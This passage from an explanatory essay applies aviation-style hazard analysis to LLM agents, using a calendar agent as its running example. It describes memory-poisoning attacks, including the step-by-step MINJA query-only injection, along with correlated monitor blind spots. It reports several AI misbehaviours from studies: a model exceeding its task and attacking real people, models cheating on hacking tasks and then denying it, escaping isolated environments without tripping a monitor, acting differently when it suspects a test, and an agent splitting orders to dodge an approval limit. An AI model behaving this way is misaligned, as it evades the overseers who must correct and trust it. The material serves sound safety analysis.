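| A-MEM | Linked notes | 19% | 71% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 4% | 30% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, with a core always in context | 26% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 10% | 40% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 25% | 67% |

Later sessions offer more opportunities than the first one, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. But a security test that stopped after the first session would miss much of the danger. The five systems also differ too much for a single probability to cover all "memory stores". When the researchers mixed task types and filled the stores beforehand with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent never obeyed in later sessions with Letta, but still did in 45% of runs with Memora.

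Where several people share a store, one of them can be the attacker. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe an attack called MINJA that requires nothing more than asking questions. Against a medical agent, it goes like this:

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under patient B.
2. The agent looks up B, and the system stores the question along with the agent's reasoning.
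3. The attacker asks similar questions, each time leaving out a bit more of the false explanation. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples and continues to look up B.
4. In the end, the store contains ordinary questions about A, answered with B's data. When another user asks about A, the agent follows these examples.

Across medical, shopping and question-answering agents, the attackers got 98.2% of their records into memory, and 76.8% of the victims' questions then led to the false reasoning. The researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Harmless records weakened the attack in one medical database, where the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, but the rate hardly changed in the shopping agent.

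### Faults that nobody planted

A memory store can also pick up errors through ordinary use. Suppose the missing time zones from the worksheet make Bob's morning meetings appear in the afternoon. The agent concludes that Bob prefers afternoon meetings and saves a note saying so. The note is still there after a programmer fixes the time zones the next day.

Sometimes an agent's notes get worse even though the experience behind them is sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write lessons from correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could solve without any memory, and update the lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles with these lessons. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle. Repeated piecemeal rewriting had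 caused the decline, and the researchers recommend keeping the raw records and summarising less often.

Leaving things out seems to be the commonest error. In tests for *TRUSTMEM* (2026), the most reliable method omitted something important in 8.08% of memory updates, and distorted or invented facts in less than 0.2%. If omissions are independent, the chance of at least one in ten updates is

1 − (1 − 0.0808)¹⁰ ≈ 57%

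The calendar agent's note about skipping confirmations could omit the words "this week only." *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes this kind of drift, in which an agent turns a one-off request into a permanent default without the user noticing.

Even an accurate note can do harm when it influences a task it isn't relevant to. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's character, such as being careful with money, for tasks where these traits shouldn't have mattered. The notes made the models choose worse settings for their tool calls in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% for neutral notes. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to provoke the effect, so it is presumably rarer in normal use.

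When users share a memory store, an agent may use an accurate note that belongs to someone else. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents in a simulated set of apps, with users' login details in one store. In 29 runs with no attacker, the agent used another person's login token and still passed the official success test. This happened mainly when the store had no token for the right user and the other person's token was worded like the user's own record. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that separating users' notes, or checking who owns a note before using it, can block leaks between users.

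### What aviation calls a latent failure

Aircraft engineers have long dealt with faults that nobody notices at first. If the backup pump in the brake system fails while the main circuit works, the crew may not find out until they need the pump. U.S. regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a significant latent failure as one that would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with other specific failures or events. The usual remedy is a scheduled check, which regulators can make a condition of the aircraft's approval.

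The interval between checks determines how long a fault can last. Suppose faults arise at random at a rate of λ per day, and engineers check every T days and repair whatever they find. If λT is small, the chance of a fault between two checks is about λT. On average it arises halfway through and lasts for the remaining T/2 days. The average share of time with a fault is therefore

λT × (T/2) ÷ T = λT/2

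MathPages' *The Arsenal Companion* uses the same approximation for aircraft, then divides by the length of a flight to get a rate per flight hour.

If the calendar agent saves one bad note every 1,000 days and someone checks the store every 30 days, the store contains a bad note 0.001 × 30 ÷ 2 = 1.5% of the time, or between five and six days a year. Checking weekly would reduce this to 0.35%. According to MathPages, the FAA requires λT to be below 1/1000 for a latent failure that leaves an aircraft one further failure from catastrophe. The calendar agent's λT is 0.03, thirty times that limit, and meeting the limit would require checking the store more than once a day. A misdirected email does far less harm than a plane crash, but a limit of this kind might be justified for an agent that makes payments.

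The comparison also suggests a few practical measures. A reviewer needs something to check the notes against, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes periodically comparing them with a log that nobody can alter. Notes could also expire unless the user renews them, which would limit how long a fault can last even if every check misses it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a gentler version, in which the program relies less on a note as it ages.

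An agent could store each note's origin with the note, as in maintenance records. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) makes it a design principle to establish, before saving a memory, where it comes from and whether anyone intended it. In tests for *Forget to Improve* (2026), checking origins reduced the success rate of planted memories from about 80% to zero, although the check was less effective when origins were forged.

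### Where the comparison breaks down

A latent failure on an aircraft usually does harm only in combination with another failure or an unusual event, but the false preference can do harm during an ordinary request. If the user moves two meetings a week, a false preference that stays in memory for 15 days will misdirect about four emails, so the 1.5% figure greatly understates the problem.

The formula also assumes that faults arise at random. A stranger who knew the schedule could send the invitation just after a check and get nearly 30 days instead of an average of 15. Attackers can also raise λ by trying more often. If one sent an invitation every day and half of them produced a bad note, λT would be 15, and the approximation would no longer work. The exact formula gives

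1 − (1 − e⁻¹⁵)/15 ≈ 93%

so the store would contain a bad note almost all the time. Expiry dates wouldn't help much either. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker can write to memory immediately before the victim uses the agent.

A false preference is harder to detect than a faulty pump, which a mechanic can test, because it looks just like a real preference. If checks are T days apart and each finds a bad note with probability d, the note lasts for T × (1/d − 1/2) days on average. With monthly checks that miss half of all bad notes, the average is 45 days, and the share of time with a bad note in memory rises to 4.5%. These figures are optimistic, because a check that misses a note once will probably miss it again.

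Automatic checks may miss far more than half of the attacks on an agent's memory. The screening system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) caught 83.2% of ordinary prompt injections but refused none of 360 memories that simply stated something false. Dong and colleagues wrote a prompt that detected 131 of 135 malicious queries to a medical agent but none of the 135 sent to a shopping agent. A more general prompt caught 53 of the shopping queries but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical queries.

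Checks on origin have limits too. When an agent summarises a web page, the summary looks like the agent's own harmless note, which *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compares to laundering. The program therefore has to copy the source's label to the summary, much as FIDES does within a session. It also has to decide how to treat outside notes, most of which are true. *Utility Under Attack* found that a strong ranking penalty made these notes practically impossible to retrieve if a moderately relevant trusted note was available. In the calendar agent, such a penalty could prevent the agent from retrieving Bob's real preferences, since Bob is an outsider too.

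Perhaps the most important difference from a broken pump is that a faulty memory can produce more faulty memories. After the agent has copied in the events desk three times, it may save a new note that notices normally go there. Deleting the original preference then doesn't fix the fault, because the new note remains and expires later. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned attacks, of the later sessions that retrieved malicious text, between 37% and 63% retrieved some that the agent had written into memory after the first session.

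In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a related process called error reproduction, in which a faulty rule affects what the agent does and the agent later derives the same rule from the record of its own actions. Their remedy is to have the agent keep those records but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. Agents that did this generally succeeded more often than those that stored their rules, but mistakes in the records could still influence later tasks.

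Copying also affects when and how to check a memory store. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied stores to which an agent adds its own conclusions without deleting anything. Whether a store filled up with false records usually depended on the first few steps, and the timing of corrections mattered more than their number. A filter that admitted only notes consistent with the existing ones made things worse when most of the existing notes were false. The tests were mostly synthetic, but the results suggest checking a new store often at first instead of waiting a month.

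### More columns for the worksheet

An analyst using STPA could find the false preference by asking when the command to save a note would be unsafe, and a security engineer could find it by following the invitation's text into the store. The block worksheet already has a place for it, under unrequested output from the model. What it lacks is a reason to keep tracing after the session ends. Some extra columns would supply one:

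| Extra column | Entry for the false preference |
|---|---|
| Could this reach the memory store? | Yes, the model can save text from an invitation |
| Who wrote the text? | An outsider |
| Who might read it later? | Any later session in which the user moves a meeting |
| What could that session do with it? | Send email to an address that the outsider chose |
| How long could it go unnoticed? | 30 days with monthly checks, or longer if a check misses it |
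| What might copy it? | Later notes about who received a notice |
| How would someone remove it? | Delete the note and everything derived from it |

The columns on who wrote the text and what a later session could do with it would be enough to catch the fault in the example. A safeguard based on both would be to save a preference only if the user typed or confirmed it. The memory store should have separate rows for writing, retrieving and summarising, each with the same columns.

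For each of the 40 rows, not only those about memory, the analyst should ask whether the failure could reach the store. The missing time zones could reach it through the note about Bob's afternoons. A programmer who fixed the bug would then know to look for notes the agent had saved while the bug was present.

The authorship column is less useful when the agent misreads its own user. If someone says "don't bother asking me today" and the summary drops "today", the column will correctly name the user as the source, but the note will still be wrong. For such rows, the store has to keep the original sentence and its date so that whoever checks the note can compare it with what the user said.

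## Whether a language model's failures can be listed and rated in advance

A model can misread its user in countless ways, such as dropping the word "today" from a summary, and nobody could give each one a row. The difficulty starts with the model's entry in the table of stated jobs, which is to produce whatever "best serves the user's request". An analyst can check whether `update_event` has done its job, but nobody has written down what best serving the user means for every request and context.

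A brake valve can fail in only a few ways, such as sticking open, sticking shut, leaking or moving too slowly. A language model can produce any text, so although the worksheet's five prompts still apply to it, "wrong output" has to cover everything from a mistyped date to a plausible but false reason for moving Bob's meeting.

### A block without a specification

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI with the critical systems they have worked on for decades. They divide the engineering of something like an autopilot into eight steps:

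1. Describe the environment, including the weather, the sensors and the people.
2. State what effect the system should have on that environment.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished product meet the safety requirements.
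8. Argue from the evidence that all this is enough to justify using the system.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, poor verification has not caused any accidents in modern aircraft. They trace failures such as the 737 MAX's to inadequate checking of the safety requirements. Deciding what to require is hard even when engineers understand every part.

The specification and its verification also become hard with a trained model, because nobody can fully explain the model's outputs. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know what customers will connect it to, so can't describe the environment or look for hazards in it. Bloomfield and Rushby leave that work to whoever builds the application.

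The owner of the calendar agent is in a better position and can complete at least part of the list: every kind of action, though not every harmful text. The model affects the world only through its replies and tool requests, so its mistakes end in one of a few actions: reading events, changing an event, sending text to an address, saving a note or telling the user something. A program can check an address against a list of colleagues, but it can't check a sentence against a list of all the ways to reveal a medical appointment, because "he'll be at the clinic until three" may not share a word with the event's title.

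Watching a model for a while won't reveal all the ways it can fail. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's strengths are a poor guide to its weaknesses. They imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent handles complex market data well but reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory, and a fourth books a fleet of trucks. Nobody used to human forecasters that skilled would think to include misreading a bar chart in a hazard table. A slight change of wording can also alter what a model does, and the same model may act differently under identical conditions.

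### Ratings that look like measurements

Many FMEA worksheets rank their rows by a risk priority number, the same product of severity, occurrence and detection ratings as in the car study, but on scales from 1 to 10. Two of the calendar agent's rows might come out like this:

- The model obeys an instruction in a stranger's invitation: 10 × 2 × 3 = 60
- The memory store returns Bob's outdated preference: 3 × 5 × 4 = 60

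Two failures can get the same score even though one gives an outsider control of the agent and the other is a nuisance, so the scores wouldn't help a team that could fix only one. The ratings are only ranks. A severity of 10 isn't twice as severe as a 5, so multiplying the ratings doesn't produce a measurement. The 1,000 possible combinations of three ratings from 1 to 10 give only 120 different products, and 24 of those combinations give 60, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

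For a pump, an engineer can base the occurrence rating on how often similar pumps have failed. For the model's row, the rating is close to a guess. If the right rating could be anything from 2 to 8, the score could range from 60 to 240. The right rating may also rise suddenly once an attacker discovers that the trick works.

Sorting the rows by severity first would avoid the tie and is closer to how aviation uses severity classes. The team could then order the rows within each class by occurrence, where that has been measured. Detection ratings need similar caution, particularly if the detector is another language model.

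### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose two reviewers look at every action the calendar agent proposes, and each misses 1% of the harmful ones. If they miss independently, the share that gets past both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a weakness they share. Both miss those cases, which are 0.1% of all harmful actions, and their other misses still coincide occasionally by chance:

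0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 0.11%, or eleven times as many.

| Share of misses in common | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| A tenth | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

A third reviewer with the same weakness barely helps, although the calculation for independent reviewers promises a hundredfold improvement.

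In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. The cheapest monitor is a second copy of the agent's own model, but it is also the most likely to share the agent's weaknesses. A copy would probably approve the medical email for the same reason the agent wrote it, and a stranger's text that has misled the agent may also mislead a copy that reviews the whole context.

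Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. In their example, five agents that are variants of one base model look for financial fraud. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate.

A model from another supplier should share fewer weaknesses, but perhaps not as few as hoped. Reid and colleagues point out that different models often have similar architectures and overlapping training data. A team can measure how often both reviewers miss the same actions by giving them the same 10,000 harmful actions. If each misses 1%, or 100 actions, about one joint miss would suggest independence, while 11 would suggest that they share about a tenth of their misses.

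Ordinary code that blocks outside addresses has weaknesses too, but they are unlikely to be the same as a language model's. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple external guards like this, which can enforce a limit without needing to model the inside of the component they monitor. They compare relying on adjustments to the AI model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

### Levels in place of probabilities

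Aviation also has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, such as mistakes in software, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. Engineers can measure how quickly pumps wear out, but a mistake in a program is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever certain inputs arrive.

Engineers therefore give software a development assurance level instead of a failure probability. As EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, explained in a reply to industry comments, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process. The level depends on how severe a failure would be, although a design with independent backups can justify a lower one for some parts. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, then sets the work for each level:

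| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision, showing that each can change the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| Minor | D | 26 | Every high-level requirement |
| No safety effect | E | None | Nothing |

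At the higher levels, engineers also have to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and people who didn't do the work have to check more of it. These steps don't help if the requirement is wrong. An FAA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C found that the standard places "foundational reliance" on the system requirements and on a separate safety process.

A trained model doesn't fit this scheme. SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, have had a joint committee on the problem since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses why existing standards can't reliably be used for AI. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give the main reasons. Engineers normally work from requirements, but a model's behaviour comes from data. People can't directly understand the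 resulting design or trace its details back to a requested function.

Test coverage also reveals almost nothing about what a language model will write later. The program that runs a neural network repeats a small set of arithmetic operations on billions of learned numbers, so writing a single email could execute almost every statement in it and satisfy the coverage rule for level C.

### Where the machine-learning standards stand

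The committee's answer is a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It covers a model's development from requirements and data through to installation. Engineers must still do an FHA first, and they can't use the standard if the result requires a level above C. The first issue also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and it doesn't allow the model to keep learning in service. It doesn't cover human factors or information security.

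Today's chat models would also fall outside it, because their developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue, but even the first issue has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow by mid-2027.

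EASA is writing regulations in parallel. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. The announcement, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, leaves generative AI for a later extension. The comment period closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present.

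In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also concedes that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, as engineers do for conventional systems. It wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. If somebody independently checks everything a tool produces, the tool may need no formal approval. The calendar agent's confirmation step would count as such a check only if users read the emails, and EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

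Aviation's levels shouldn't be copied directly. A leaked diagnosis has no safety effect on aviation's scale, so the calendar agent would get level E, which requires no assurance work from its developers. The principle that more serious failures need more evidence and more independent checking is still useful, but the team has to apply it to its own severity classes.

### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues suggest a different kind of evidence, which doesn't require a full specification. They write for organisations that run several agents and control how all of them are set up, and they describe six ways such a group of agents can fail. The examples in the last column show these failures among agents in one office.

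| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes the starting point for others | A misread date leads to a wrong room booking and a wrong flight |
| Communication failure | Agents misinterpret, lose or endlessly repeat messages | "Friday" means this week to one agent and next week to another |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | All the agents misread one client's date format |
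| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of questioning it | Three agents accept a wrong deadline because the first stated it confidently |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another knows or will do | Bob's agent doesn't mention his holiday because it assumes the others know |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the group's expense | Each agent protects its user's mornings, so every meeting ends up at six in the evening |

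The last row can get elaborate. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a purchasing agent tries to keep shelves full while a finance agent tries to save cash. The finance agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the purchasing agent splits its orders into batches of $9,999.

The list gives an analyst somewhere to start, but it can't be complete, so Reid and colleagues propose to look for what is missing by testing in four stages:

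1. Run the agents many times in simplified simulations.
2. Test them under realistic conditions, but isolated from anything real.
3. Try them on a small scale with real users and extra supervision.
4. Deploy them fully, monitor for the known failures, and give people a way to report new ones.

A team moves to the next stage only when the current results agree with those from the stage before. It also compares different kinds of evidence, such as logs, deliberate attacks and the performance of people doing the same job. If emails are misdirected in 0.5% of simulated runs but 3% of pilot runs, something in the simulation is wrong, and the team should find out what before going further.

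Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of four, 0.5% becomes 2%. They give no formula for choosing the factor and only advise using a larger one for complicated settings, so this may bring back some of the guesswork of the occurrence rating. They also acknowledge that close supervision during a pilot can hide problems that appear when the supervisors leave.

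A more basic limit on testing is the number of runs it requires. If an agent gets through N independent runs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. So 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 support a claim that it is below one in 10,000. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures would take three billion clean hours. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn that everyday methods don't scale to the confidence that critical systems need. For an agent that moves meetings, though, 1% might be good enough for the rows rated marginal.

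### How often current models misbehave

Even a measured rate can be hard to enter in a worksheet. In tests AISI reported in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

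Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The behaviour was also inconsistent. Testers who had stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(34/43)³ ≈ 0.49

AISI's researchers then repeated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. So an analyst can't rate a failure as unlikely just because the model correctly answers a question about it. Models also can't be relied on to report their failures afterwards. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another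 AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most wouldn't admit it.

The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrates how much a rate depends on what the testers count. AISI told models to break out of simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the results for the weakest environment. In 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out, it escaped without setting off an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. But Mythos 5.2 had refused to try in 64% of all runs, so the rate over all runs was

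0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

An analyst could defend either number. The 45% is more relevant to a user whose requests the model wouldn't refuse, and the 16% to someone who makes the same requests as AISI. Neither is a rate for ordinary use, because AISI asked for the bad behaviour and tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

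### Models that suspect a test

A language model, unlike a pump, can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

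A clean test record could be much less informative if the model can suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a team runs an agent 1,000 times without a failure, which would normally support a failure rate below 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs and behaved well only for that reason, only the other 40 runs would count as evidence, and they support a rate below about 7%. This is a pessimistic reading, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

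It is harder to establish how often models behave differently because they suspect a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's own figures. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that suspicion of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether suspicion made those choices better or worse.

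Suspecting a test could make a model behave worse or better. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and this may have made its behaviour worse. Later models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was responsible.

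Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. A team with a worksheet can apply this advice by raising a row's occurrence rating as soon as a failure appears in testing, and lowering it only after a long period of real use with no recorded failures.

### Diagrams that go out of date

These ratings apply to one version of one agent. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. An agent's owner, however, can add a tool in an afternoon, and Reid and colleagues consider an agent with a new tool or a reworded prompt to be effectively a different agent.

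If the calendar agent gets a fourth tool, for booking rooms, the worksheet needs five new rows. The number of possible flows between the tools and the memory store rises from 16 to 25. The model's existing rows also need review, because the model now chooses among four tools and might book a room when it should have sent an email.

A new version of the model is easier to overlook because the diagram stays the same. The supplier may even replace the model without changing its name. The diagram should therefore give exact version numbers for both the model and the reviewer. An upgrade could put both on the same model, and two checks that used to be fairly independent would then miss mostly the same errors. The new model may also interpret notes in the memory store differently from the old model that wrote them.

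Part of the checking can be automatic. The loop program already has a list of the tools and their descriptions, because it sends them to the model. Each time it starts, it could compare these and the version numbers with those in the worksheet, and exit if they differ. This check wouldn't detect a password that the agent finds on the user's computer, because passwords aren't on the list of tools.

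A team that changes its agent every week needs 300 clean runs after each change, or 15,600 a year, to keep claiming a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it would need more than 1.5 million a year. It could rerun only the tests for the rows that a change affects, but with a model it's hard to know which rows those are. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the agent's instructions without changing their meaning and checking whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the team should probably repeat all the tests after even a small edit.
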